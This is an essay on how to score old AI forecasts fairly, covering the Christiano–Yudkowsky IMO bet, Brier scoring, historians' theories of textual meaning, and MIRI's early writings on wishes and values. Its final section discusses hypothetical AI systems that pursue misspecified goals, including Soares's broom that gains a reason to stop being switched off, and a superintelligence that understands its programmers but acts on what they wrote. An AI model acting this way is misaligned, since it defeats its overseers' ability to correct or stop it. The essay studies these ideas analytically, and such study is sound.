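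- **Hardest problem.** Under the same conditions, an AI solves the single hardest problem. He put himself below 4%. Yudkowsky gave no figure.

People can argue about which problem is hardest, so Christiano wrote a rule for choosing it. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). Otherwise, it would be problem 6.

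The rule mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which the company called the hardest of the contest. But problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so by Christiano's rule the hardest was problem 3, which AlphaProof didn't solve. Google DeepMind also said its systems needed up to three days for some problems, far longer than the contest allows.

### Letter and spirit

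Manifold had a market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreement about AI winning gold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The two forecasters would judge the outcome themselves, because the market would resolve Yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

After OpenAI announced its o3 models, one trader thought the bet would be settled "at least in spirit" if a new model won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another trader, who had just bet 10,000 units of Manifold's play money on No, answered that the AI had to exist *before* the contest, so a new model could only qualify on the 2025 problems. A third worried that one of the forecasters would end up claiming to be right in spirit while admitting that he was wrong by the letter.

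Christiano sided with the stricter reading. Before the 2025 contest, he also published his own detailed conditions. The AI had to solve enough problems completely to earn gold, with no partial credit. Its makers couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems, or run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. If they announced a result within a week and nothing suggested they had adjusted the system, he would give them the benefit of the doubt.

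Christiano admitted that Yudkowsky's phrase "by end of 2025" might allow a later attempt at the 2025 problems. He would have given that version about a 10% chance. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, Christiano wrote, then "we just weren't predicting the same event".

In the end this didn't matter. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the model kept to the human time limits, used no tools, and had its proofs graded by three former medallists whom OpenAI had chosen. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems. Mowshowitz reports in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the IMO's president confirmed Google's result.

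These results fit Christiano's detailed conditions well. Five complete solutions earn 35 points even without partial credit, and both companies announced their results within a week of the exam. Outsiders can't verify everything about how the companies prepared and ran their systems, and the mathematician Terence Tao warned that results mean little when a company doesn't disclose its method in advance. Christiano's benefit of the doubt covers most of what outsiders can't verify, and Google's result doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's claims are true.

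Neither system solved problem 6. It was a combinatorics problem, so Christiano's rule selects it as the hardest.

Other markets on the same contest were worded differently and had very different results. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No because neither company had released its model to the public. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* drew 929 traders and about a million dollars. It was to resolve Yes if any AI won gold by the end of the year, but its rules named the IMO Grand Challenge and a separate prize as the deciding sources. In the last recorded trades, a share that would pay a dollar on Yes cost a tenth of a cent. The traders seem to have concluded that neither source would declare a winner, although most people going by the title alone would have answered Yes.

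### Who did better?

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its simplest form it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who was certain and wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For a set of forecasts, the scorer takes the average.

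The gold medal prediction came true, so Christiano's 8% scores (0.08 − 1)² = 0.8464 and Yudkowsky's 16% scores (0.16 − 1)² = 0.7056. No AI solved the hardest problem in time, so Christiano's 4% scores (0.04 − 0)² = 0.0016. The table also includes the looser version, for which Christiano said in hindsight that he would have given 10%.

| Wording | Happened? | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
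| Gold, by an AI built before the contest | Yes | 8%, scores 0.8464 | 16%, scores 0.7056 |
| Hardest problem, same conditions | No | 4%, scores 0.0016 | no odds given |
| Capable of gold by the end of 2025 | Yes | 10%, scores 0.8100 | 16%, scores 0.7056 |

Yudkowsky scored better than Christiano on gold under both wordings, but neither scored well because both thought it unlikely. Christiano scored very well on the hardest problem, but there is no forecast from Yudkowsky to compare with his. Christiano would have beaten any forecast above 4%. Yudkowsky's 16% can't be used here because he gave it for an easier event.

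Where both men gave odds, the wording doesn't reverse their order. But it does determine whether the two can be compared at all, and a scorer who reports only one row of the table can make either man look like the better forecaster.

The order of Yudkowsky and Metaculus reverses depending on whether the Grand Challenge's open-source condition is applied. Under the original terms, which required open-source release, no AI succeeded, so Metaculus's 8% scores better than Yudkowsky's 16% (squared errors of 0.0064 and 0.0256). Without that condition, Yudkowsky's figure scores better than the same 8%. A hostile scorer could also quote Yudkowsky's first reply and leave out the correction he added to it. That would be literal in a way, but unfair, because he had withdrawn that wording years before the result.

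The figures are also less exact than they look. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", which could mean anything from 16% to 100%. If he privately thought 30%, his score on gold would be 0.49. Christiano had invited him to name a higher number and, after emailing him, decided to treat the forecast as "16% flat". Scoring needs a single number and this was a sensible choice, but it was Christiano's interpretation of the forecast.

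Christiano counted in *bits*, where one bit means that one forecaster gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. A gold medal would earn Yudkowsky log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit. No gold medal would earn Christiano log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. A single bet can therefore settle only a little. By this rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight, but Christiano thought it reasonable to move much less, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

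Mowshowitz calls the outcome "not super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. Christiano's words give this some support. He had written that he was more confident that hard, unusual problems would defeat machines than he was about medals, and problem 6 was of that kind. AI was also lucky that year. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), using difficulty ratings by a coach of the US team, finds only one other contest since 2000 with at least five problems as easy as these. Christiano had warned that one easy year might be enough for a gold. But he had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would manage it, whereas both winners were language models writing ordinary prose.

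None of this changes the score on gold. Christiano could have made the hardest problem the only test, but he gave odds on both that and gold. He also wrote that if an AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view, though by less than if AI had done better. That commitment is more useful than an argument about the spirit of the bet, because he made it before he knew the result.

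### Writing criteria for old texts

Christiano wrote the detailed terms for his forecast under favorable conditions. The forecast was his own and less than four years old, Yudkowsky, the other forecaster, was alive, and the contest hadn't happened yet. He still had to settle points that neither man had raised in 2021, such as how to treat an AI whose makers reported how long it took on some problems but not on others. He also found that he and Yudkowsky might have been predicting different events.

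Someone scoring an essay from 1965 or 1993 has to write all the criteria themselves. Sometimes this is harmless. I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of 2000. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, and no fair set of criteria would count one as existing by then. "More probable than not" means above 50%, so his rough Brier score is worse than 0.25.

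Vinge is harder. He expected "greater than human intelligence" by 2030, and a scorer could write at least three tests for that:

- A machine beats the best human at some demanding mental task. This had happened by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.
- A machine does better than leading professionals at nearly all mental work.
- A machine designs a more capable successor without human help.

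With enough detail, each test could pass the clairvoyance test, and each is an acceptable reading of Vinge's phrase. But they can give different verdicts on the same forecast, and Vinge's wording doesn't determine which to use. People who scored Ray Kurzweil's predictions, or the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had to make similar choices. A scorer who writes the criteria in 2026 also knows which ones machines have already met, so exact criteria can look neutral while hiding a charitable or hostile reading.

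The chess test is the easiest of the three to reject, based on context rather than dictionary definitions. People in 1993 already expected computers to win at chess before long, and nobody who heard Vinge predict the end of the human era would have thought he meant a chess victory.

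## How can a scorer recover what informed readers understood at the time?

Rejecting chess as a test of Vinge's forecast required a historical claim about what people expected in 1993, and that claim could be false. Historians of ideas have argued for more than fifty years about how to establish such claims. Much of the argument goes back to *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (Skinner, 1969). It continues in Adrian Blau's collection of papers on that essay, *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond*, which ends with a rejoinder from Skinner.

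Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, was attacking colleagues who thought the way to understand a great book was to keep rereading it. One of them was John Plamenatz, whom The New York Review of Books quotes as saying that we learn more about past writers' arguments "by weighing them over and over again" than by studying their circumstances. Many scorers of AI forecasts do less than reread the text, working instead from one sentence that somebody else quoted.

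### Four mythologies

Skinner described four habits that lead readers to find things in old texts that the authors can't have put there. He called them mythologies.

The *mythology of doctrines* is the expectation that every important writer had a view on each of the subject's standard topics. In 1324, Marsilius of Padua remarked on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern commentators know the doctrine that a free country must separate those powers, so they debated whether Marsilius had founded it. But the doctrine grew out of an argument about how Rome lost its liberty, which nobody made until some two centuries after his death. Marsilius was adapting Aristotle and wasn't discussing political freedom. Readers also make the opposite mistake and blame a writer for neglecting a topic that nobody had raised yet. Skinner objects that a writer can't fail at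 something he never tried to do.

In his 1965 paper, I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The proviso shows that he had noticed a problem, but little more. A reader today might make the mistake of finding a theory of alignment in it, or of criticising Good for not working one out.

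Skinner's *mythology of coherence* is the assumption that everything an author wrote belongs to a single system. John Locke defended a markedly authoritarian politics in his early works, but he is celebrated as a liberal for views he held in his fifties. Skinner criticised historians who knew this and still labelled Locke's politics "liberal", as if Locke at thirty was "not yet 'Locke'". He also pointed out that an apparent contradiction may be a real one, and Melamed makes the same point to charitable readers. MIRI's aims also changed over the years, so a text from 2015 is weak evidence of what its authors meant in 2001.

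Scorers are most likely to make the mistake Skinner calls *prolepsis*, which is confusing the importance a text acquired later with what its author was saying. Lamb, in *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, mentions critics who held Jean-Jacques Rousseau especially responsible for totalitarian government. It is reasonable to ask whether Rousseau's ideas later helped totalitarians, but he died in 1778 and can't have been recommending a kind of state that nobody had yet imagined.

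Praise can be anachronistic in the same way. Historians have called Locke's theory of signs "an anticipation of Berkeley's metaphysics", but Berkeley was nineteen when Locke died, so Locke can hardly have been trying to anticipate him. In Vinge's 1993 essay, the second route to superhuman intelligence was a computer network that "wakes up". Someone who says Vinge foresaw chatbots, because developers train them on internet text, is reading 2020s technology into the essay.

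The *mythology of parochialism* is the habit of explaining an unfamiliar text by whatever the reader already knows. Historians have claimed that Thomas Hobbes influenced Locke, and that Lord Bolingbroke influenced Edmund Burke, because passages in the later writer reminded them of the earlier one. Skinner wanted evidence that the later writer couldn't have found the idea anywhere else and that the likeness wasn't chance, and he thought neither claim of influence met that standard. Readers can make a similar mistake with familiar words. In 2026 an "AI agent" is usually a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. In early AI risk writing, an "agent" was anything that chose actions in pursuit of goals, and often an idealised maximiser of a utility function, so a claim about one kind of agent may not hold for the other.

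These mistakes can also occur outside European political thought. In *Texts and Traditions in Chinese and Comparative Philosophy*, Tan (2023) considers how philosophers who work on ancient Chinese texts might make them.

### What the author was doing

A scorer who avoids the four mythologies still has to work out what the text meant. Skinner advised asking what an author, writing at that date for that audience, could have intended to communicate.

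Skinner took the main idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people *do* things by saying things. A later chapter, *Interpretation and the understanding of speech acts* (Skinner, 2002), explains it with the example of a policeman who tells a skater on a pond that part of the ice is very thin. The words have an ordinary meaning, but in saying them the policeman is also warning the skater. Austin called this the *illocutionary force* of the remark, and he called any further effects, such as frightening or annoying the skater, *perlocutionary*.

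Someone can understand every word of a text and still miss the writer's intent. In 1702 Daniel Defoe published a pamphlet, *The Shortest-Way with the Dissenters*, that appeared to call for treating religious dissent as a capital crime. Its sentences were clear, but Defoe wrote them to ridicule the people who would have agreed with them.

To show how a historian can recover the force of a text, Skinner uses Machiavelli's claim that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. The procedure goes like this:

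1. Work out what the words mean, which is easy here.
2. Find out what other people were writing about mercenaries at the time.
3. Compare. If everyone said the same, Machiavelli was repeating or endorsing a commonplace. If people had once believed it and stopped, he was reminding them of it. If hardly anyone believed it, he was correcting them, or perhaps warning them.
4. Test the result. Did he hold the beliefs that someone with this intention would need? Did he have a motive? Did he take the positions elsewhere that one would then expect?

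The same steps work on Vinge's sentence about being surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge gave the dates in answer to Charles Platt's complaint about vague promises, so he was committing himself to something that people could check. This context is a better reason to score the sentence than the numbers in it, because the sentence taken alone might be a casual remark about his feelings.

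The force of a sentence also affects what would make it right. If the skater crosses the pond safely, the policeman's warning wasn't mistaken, provided the ice was thin, but a flat prediction that the skater would fall through would have been wrong. So when an old text warns of a disaster without predicting it, a scorer should ask how large the danger was, which is much harder to find out than whether the disaster happened.

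### Does the author get a veto?

In his 1969 essay, Skinner held that nobody can be said to have meant something they could never be brought to accept as a correct description of what they meant. This rule seems at first to let any author escape a bad score by saying "I never meant that."

The rule excludes only descriptions that an author *could* not have accepted. It excludes the claim that Vinge predicted large language models, because he had no such concept in 1993. But he could have understood the claim that he predicted superhuman intelligence by 2023, so the rule allows it. If he had denied that claim, his denial would have been evidence for the scorer to weigh, but the claim might still have been correct. Skinner allowed that an observer can sometimes explain what people are doing better than they can.

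In 2002 Skinner limited the author's authority further. He distinguished what a text means from what its author meant by it, and wrote that any complex text contains more meaning than its author could have intended. A text keeps its meaning even when its author intended something else. A person can even give a warning by accident, when circumstances make a remark sound like one. Skinner also denied ever believing that an author's intentions are the only or even the best guide to understanding a text, although his 1969 essay had said that the "essential aim" must be to recover the author's intention.

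Blau (2019), in *Extended Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, adds a further limit on the veto. Historians usually look for intended meaning, but "P means Q" can also mean that P logically implies Q, which Blau calls *extended meaning*. Suppose an author wrote in 2005 that every sufficiently intelligent machine will resist being switched off. The author wasn't thinking of today's language models, but the claim covers them if they are intelligent enough, so a sufficiently intelligent model that doesn't resist is a counterexample. By the same reasoning, the author deserves credit if the claim holds for machines that nobody had imagined in 2005.

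The hard part is "sufficiently intelligent", and for that the scorer has to go back to what the author intended.

### Meaning and significance

E. D. Hirsch, a literary critic, gave authors more authority than Skinner did. In his 1967 book *Validity in Interpretation*, he argued that a sequence of words could mean many things, so only an author's will can make it mean one of them. Holloway (2025), writing for theologians, still defends this view. Hirsch separated a text's *meaning*, which the author fixed, from its *significance*, which can change over time because it is how that meaning relates to something else, such as a later event or a reader's concerns.

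Scorers can use Hirsch's distinction between meaning and significance without accepting the theory behind it. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people found Vinge's essay far more interesting. Its significance had changed, but Vinge hadn't predicted anything new. A scorer who mistakes that new significance for the essay's meaning commits prolepsis.

The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that historians worried too much about keeping past and present apart. His 1984 essay *The historiography of philosophy* contrasts two ways of reading dead philosophers. *Historical reconstruction* describes what they said in terms that they and their contemporaries would have recognised. *Rational reconstruction* treats them as colleagues and restates their arguments so that people can discuss them now. *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014) summarises his conclusion that choosing between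 them is a false dilemma because both are necessary. Historians of science do both when they explain what Aristotle believed about the heavens and then say that he was wrong.

A scorer first has to describe a forecast in terms its author would have recognised, and then judge it with knowledge the author lacked. Scorers go wrong when they start judging too early and end up describing the forecast in modern terms. A steelman is a legitimate rational reconstruction as long as nobody counts it in the original author's track record.

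Skinner resisted using old texts to answer modern questions. He wrote in 1969 that there are no perennial problems in philosophy, only "individual answers to individual questions". Lamb replies that some authors *intended* to make arguments abstract enough to outlast their own circumstances. If so, a historian who cares about intentions has to respect that intention too. This objection is especially strong for AI risk texts, because their authors were often writing about machines that didn't exist yet, for readers who would live to see them, and a scorer doesn't distort such a text by testing it against later machines.

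### The best guess of an informed audience

Skinner and Hirsch both want to know what the author actually intended, but some philosophers of literature think this is slightly the wrong question. William Tolhurst proposed in 1979 that an utterance means whatever its intended audience would be most justified in thinking the author meant, given what that audience knew. Jerrold Levinson developed the idea, known as *hypothetical intentionalism*, in the 1990s. On this view, the best hypothesis about the author's intention gives the meaning of the text even if that hypothesis is false.

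Contextual reading, as a rule for scorers, is closer to this than to Skinner's view, because it concerns what an informed reader would have taken the author to be saying. The two views usually give the same reading, but they differ when an author meant one thing and gave readers good reason to believe another.

*Interchange I*, an exchange on the website nonsite.org, describes a stranded driver who says "My car ran out of gas" but privately means that the car has emerged from a cloud of argon. A stranger stops and offers a lift to the next service station. A hypothetical intentionalist would say the driver's words meant that the car needed fuel, whatever the driver had in mind. One contributor objects that this kind of account still relies on intention, but replaces what the speaker really meant with what listeners could plausibly believe the speaker meant.

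That objection is fair if the goal is to understand the driver, but a scorer has a different goal. People read a forecast to decide what to believe or do, and they can rely only on a meaning they had some way of discovering. A forecaster's score therefore shouldn't change because they privately meant something cleverer or sillier.

Levinson makes one exception that helps with AI texts. He thinks the author's real intention does decide what *kind* of work a text is, such as a story or a report. Whether an early passage about a runaway machine was a forecast or an illustration is a question of that kind. But someone embarrassed by a failed forecast would also say it was only an illustration, so signs that were visible at the time, such as dates or a fairy-tale setting, are better evidence than a statement made twenty years later.

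### A useful habit, not a guarantee

Bevir (2000), in *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation*, argues that studying context is a useful habit but not, as Skinner held, a requirement for understanding a text. He distinguishes the *prior theory* that people bring to an utterance from the *passing theory* by which they come to understand it. When Mrs Malaprop boasts of "a nice derangement of epitaphs" in Richard Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, the audience starts with the ordinary meanings of those words, which don't help, and quickly works out that she means an arrangement of epithets. The right background knowledge is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Bevir concludes that we should judge an interpretation by its results, as we judge a mathematical proof, and not by how anyone arrived at it.

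He is right that a reader who knows nothing about 1993 might understand Vinge perfectly. The comparison with proofs is weaker, because anyone can check a proof by reading it, but a scorer needs evidence to check an interpretation against its rivals, and much of it comes from the period. A scorer who decides beforehand that the context won't matter is judging documents they haven't seen.

### Ranking the evidence

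The best evidence is the rest of the same text, as with the dates in the body of Vinge's essay. If the text doesn't settle the question, other evidence can help. It usually deserves trust in this order:

1. **The author's other writing from about the same date.** It comes from the same mind, with the same vocabulary, before anyone knew the result. "About the same date" has to be taken seriously, because of people like Locke. A letter or private draft shows what the author intended, but readers couldn't have used it, so it counts for less in a contextual reading than something the author published.
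2. **Replies and reviews from the time.** These show directly how people took the text. Hostile ones are useful, since critics have a reason to pin down exactly what they are attacking. They also have a reason to exaggerate it. The most valuable reply is one that restates the claim and gets an answer from the author, who then had a chance to correct it.
3. **The vocabulary then in use.** Old papers, textbooks and mailing lists show what "agent" or "human-level" usually meant. They can rule out a reading that relies on a later sense of a word. They rarely choose between two senses that were both current, and an author may have been using a word in a new way, as Vinge did with "singularity".
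4. **The author's later recollection.** The author knows things that nobody else does, but memory fades, and people prefer to remember having been right.

This order can have exceptions, because whether a later statement came before the outcome matters more than how many years after the original it was written. Vinge restated his range of 2005 to 2030 in notes for a 2010 talk. He wrote them thirteen years before 2023, the earlier deadline that some scorers give him, so he wasn't adjusting his story to fit the result.

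Skinner's own 1969 essay is a test case. In *Quentin Skinner*, an interview for the journal EspacesTemps, he recalled using the phrase "history of ideas" ironically in the essay's title. The essay gives this some support, since he argued there that an idea has no history apart from the people who used it. But he also promised "the appropriate method by which to study the history of ideas", with no sign of irony. A cautious historian would say that he was probably sceptical about the phrase in 1969, but that the irony is hard to find without his later explanation.

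### Saying how sure one is

Even with this evidence, any claim about an author's intention is an inference that new evidence could overturn, as Skinner accepts. Some texts have too little context for even a plausible guess. For example, Friedrich Nietzsche left a scrap of paper that reads "I have forgotten my umbrella", and nobody will ever know what he intended by writing it.

In *Uncertainty and the history of ideas*, Blau (2011) says that historians should both reduce uncertainty and report it. To reduce it, they should gather evidence from different sources and compare competing explanations. Looking for evidence that fits a favourite explanation works much less well, because they can almost always find some. To report uncertainty, they should tell readers how strong they think the evidence is, instead of just stating what happened.

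A rough calculation shows why independent sources matter. Suppose a scorer starts with even odds on whether informed readers took the deadline in Vinge's essay to be 2023 or 2030. In 1998 Robin Hanson gave Vinge's view as "probably by 2030". The scorer might guess that Hanson was four times as likely to write this if 2030 was the usual reading, which moves the odds for 2030 to 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose a second reader also gives 2030, and that this is three times as likely if 2030 was the usual reading. If the second reader worked independently, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. If the second reader copied the date from Hanson, the odds stay at 4 to 1. The multipliers are guesses, but writing them down lets others dispute them.

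A scorer should also keep doubt about the reading separate from doubt about the facts. "Vinge's forecast was probably wrong" could mean that the scorer isn't sure what he predicted, or isn't sure what has happened since. The scorer would be more informative by writing that informed readers very probably took the deadline to be 2030, so the forecast is probably still open, and that the score would be different if they took it to be 2023.

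### Which readers, and what if they were mistaken?

Scorers can cheat by choosing which readers count as "informed." An admirer of the author can count only people who followed the work closely, most of whom were also admirers, while a critic can count journalists who skimmed it. Tolhurst's answer, the audience the author intended, is a good start, but an author who posts an essay online may have several audiences in mind.

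The safest approach is to define "informed" by what people had read and what they knew about the subject, before looking at what they concluded. This definition includes a sceptic who had read the whole essay and the work it cited, but not an enthusiast who had read only the abstract. It matters for MIRI's essay on wishes because people still disagree about how early readers understood it.

Informed readers may also have disagreed at the time. It is better to compare their reasons than to count how many held each reading, because ten people on one mailing list may have got theirs from the same person. One side may have missed a definition, or the author may have corrected somebody. If careful readers still disagreed after that, the scorer should record the text as ambiguous. Nick Bostrom read Vinge carefully in 1998 and couldn't tell which of three things Vinge meant by "the singularity",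 so a scorer in 2026 would need to find something Bostrom missed to be sure of the answer.

Sometimes nearly everyone misreads a text in the same way. Patterson (1990), in *Intention*, describes a strict view of what an author then owes the public. The critics W. K. Wimsatt and Monroe Beardsley, who attacked the use of authors' intentions in a 1946 essay, held that a published poem belongs to the public. Patterson compares them to the judges of William Prynne, an English lawyer who in 1633 published an attack on the theatre that seemed to insult the queen, who liked to act. The court rejected his plea that he had meant no harm, and he lost part of his ears. Patterson also faults the critics for never asking whether a critic might mistake a personal opinion for a public standard.

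Hines argues in *Misunderstanding and Meaning Change* that misunderstanding is itself a way for meaning to change. That seems true of slogans. If enough people misunderstand a slogan, the misunderstanding becomes its public meaning, and anyone studying the slogan's influence has to use that meaning. But the claim the slogan now expresses isn't in the original text.

Under a contextual reading, the scorer grades the informed audience's best hypothesis about what the author meant, which may differ from the most common reading because most readers are in a hurry. An author isn't responsible for a misreading, however common, if the text and its public context gave a careful reader enough to avoid it. But if careful readers would have made the same mistake, the text was misleading, and the scorer should grade what those readers took from it.

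If an author learns about a misreading and then repeats the same words without correcting it, the repetition is a new text with a new date, and by then the author knows how readers will take it.

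## What did the early MIRI writings on wishes and values claim?

For years, MIRI's authors wrote stories about machines that grant wishes badly. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what people meant by their requests, and some readers concluded that the stories had been wrong. The authors replied that these readers had misunderstood the stories, and both sides have cited the same few texts ever since. Most of the texts date from 2007 to 2017. They are a good test of charitable, literal and contextual reading because there is plenty of evidence of how people understood them at the time.

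### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a person in a wheelchair outside a burning building, with their elderly mother inside. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. The pump has no mind and doesn't accept instructions in English. Its owner can only set the probability of a reset for each outcome. For example, if heads has a 99% chance of triggering a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to end up tails as heads.

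In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", a person owns an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a wished-for outcome occurs, and uses it to try to get their mother out of a burning building. The owner shows the pump a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air, which fits the wish because it moves her far from the centre. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The pump has a button for undoing regretted wishes, but a burning beam kills the owner before they can press it.

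Yudkowsky explains that the wish left out almost everything the owner cares about. The owner wants her alive, but also unburned and not traumatised, and would rather the family dog survived too. These judgements contain a finite but large amount of information, and nobody can tell in advance which of them a given wish will need. He concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." A safe genie would have to share the values behind the wish, and then nobody would need to spell the wish out.

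The pump doesn't understand anything, so it can't misunderstand its owner. Yudkowsky's defenders rely heavily on this detail. His critics point out that he compared the endless patches to programming arithmetic one sum at a time or a chess machine one position at a time, which suggests he had AI in mind.

### A genie that understands

In September 2013 Rob Bensinger published a follow-up, *The genie knows but doesn't care*, and this time the genie was explicitly an AI. He was answering the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had argued that a machine which couldn't tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everybody on a dopamine drip" would be confused about so much else that it could never become dangerous.

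Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant. His argument was about when it would know:

1. Programmers have to write the goals of an early system, which he called a seed AI, before it is clever enough to grasp what they really want.
2. The seed improves itself and becomes superintelligent, but keeps the goals it started with.
3. It now understands the programmers' intentions perfectly, and acts on what they wrote instead.

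Bensinger argued that telling a seed AI to become friendly once it is clever enough doesn't help, because somebody has to write that instruction in code too, and the seed can't yet work out what "friendly" means. He also considered programming a machine to follow the real meaning of its instructions, but thought this might be as hard as programming in human values directly. He granted that the problem would be solved if anyone found code that made an AI care about its programmers' true intentions.

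Bensinger accepted that a superintelligence would understand people, but he doubted that anyone would have a machine that understood them early enough to be useful. Much of the later dispute would have been shorter if both sides had distinguished these two claims.

### The broom and the cauldron

Soares (2017), then MIRI's executive director, based *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* on a talk at Google. He used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a program that gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The broom then looks for actions that maximize its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full.

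Soares named two difficulties. First, Mickey's scoring would have included many other outcomes, such as −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death. Second, a machine that maximises a probability always has a reason to do more. Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and adding more buckets would raise this to 99.99% at a 1% risk of a flood. The broom gains 0.0009 by its own score, so it keeps pouring. By Mickey's score, the extra buckets are worth 0.0009 − (0.01 × 10) = −0.0991, so he would want it to stop.

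The second difficulty makes the first much worse, because a machine that pushes hard to raise a score will turn small omissions from that score into large losses. It also gives the broom a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Soares told his audience, "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic."

### What Barnett argued

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, set out the best-known case that GPT-4 should change MIRI's mind. People often misreport it. He does not say that MIRI expected AI to fail to understand human values, and he put a note at the top of his essay asking readers not to come away with that idea. His argument is:

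1. *Value specification* is the problem of writing down or otherwise pinpointing what people want, in a form a machine could be made to pursue. Barnett has in mind an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would.
2. An AI that understands human values doesn't automatically provide such a function, because it might lie about them or refuse to answer. People need something they can consult and use.
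3. MIRI thought that two things would be hard: getting this function, and getting an AI to care about maximising it.
4. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when people ask which outcomes are good, and it generally carries out instructions as people intended them. It doesn't fully solve the first problem, but it is well on the way.
5. MIRI should therefore think alignment somewhat easier than it used to, even if the second problem is as hard as ever.

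He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment is solved.

His textual evidence for the third step is good. On Arbital, a reference site where MIRI explained its ideas, the entry on value identification (another name for value specification) listed the complexity of human values as a central difficulty. Another Arbital page described the function that researchers would ideally want and reported that, as of 2017, every formal proposal for such a function had failed. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In the Google talk, Soares said that the critical work lay mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure that the machine's search for actions was correctly connected to the result, which Barnett rightly treats as two problems.

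Another passage of the talk supports Barnett more directly. Soares imagines someone handing him a box that can take any mathematical function and find an input that makes its value extremely large. He says he wouldn't know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe. The box always optimises exactly the function he gives it, but he can't write one that would produce the technology safely.

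But the box also shows how good the function would have to be. Barnett describes value specification both as finding a function that closely matches human judgement and as finding one that a machine could safely optimise, which are different goals. Suppose a function agrees with ordinary people, except that in every million outcomes it gives top marks to one that is disastrous. Someone who asks it about ten outcomes has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing such a mistake. A machine that searches ten million outcomes for the highest score will find about ten, each with top marks. GPT-4 could easily pass a test of how closely it matches human judgement and still be useless for Soares's box.

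Barnett expects the objection that human-level judgement isn't good enough. He answers that this objection conflicts with the 2007 essay, where Yudkowsky wrote about the judgements "you would make", not those of some ideal being. Barnett is right about whose judgement Yudkowsky meant, but his answer doesn't address the rare mistakes, which he mentions only briefly as "edge instantiation".

### Knowing and wanting

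In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He added that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". The essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, roughly the length of the shortest program that could reproduce them. This mattered to a larger argument about what people would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

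In a comment later that year, Yudkowsky explained the idea further by distinguishing a system's beliefs, which it uses to predict the world, from its preferences, which it uses to choose among possible futures. He compares this with David Hume's point that statements about what *is* don't settle what *ought* to be. As an illustration, he supposes that human values take 13,333 bits to describe, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, though he thinks anything between a hundred bits and a billion would pose much the same problem. A superintelligence could have all 13,333 bits in its beliefs without any of them affecting its preferences. On this account, he did not argue in the 2007 essay that getting the bits into the preferences is difficult. Nothing he argued there rules out that people might do it by typing in 13,333 answers. The claim that it is difficult belongs to other parts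 of the larger argument.

This fully answers anyone who says that MIRI thought AI wouldn't know what people value, but it answers Barnett poorly, because he had said the opposite. Barnett replied that language models carry out people's intentions as well as know them. Another commenter, cubefox, had made the same point about InstructGPT, an earlier model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Cubefox conceded that such models sometimes go wrong in ways that don't look like ignorance, such as writing a rhyming poem when asked for one that doesn't rhyme.

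Barnett had a better reply available, about the number of bits. A short program can refer to something very complicated. If a computer already holds a model that rates outcomes well, a program can use everything the model has learned with a single line that queries the model about what is good. The values are still complicated, but programmers have very little left to write. One participant in the debate answered that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. That program would be short too, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others thought this comparison was unfair because the person on the phone would be slower and less well informed than the machine, whereas a language model could be built into the machine.

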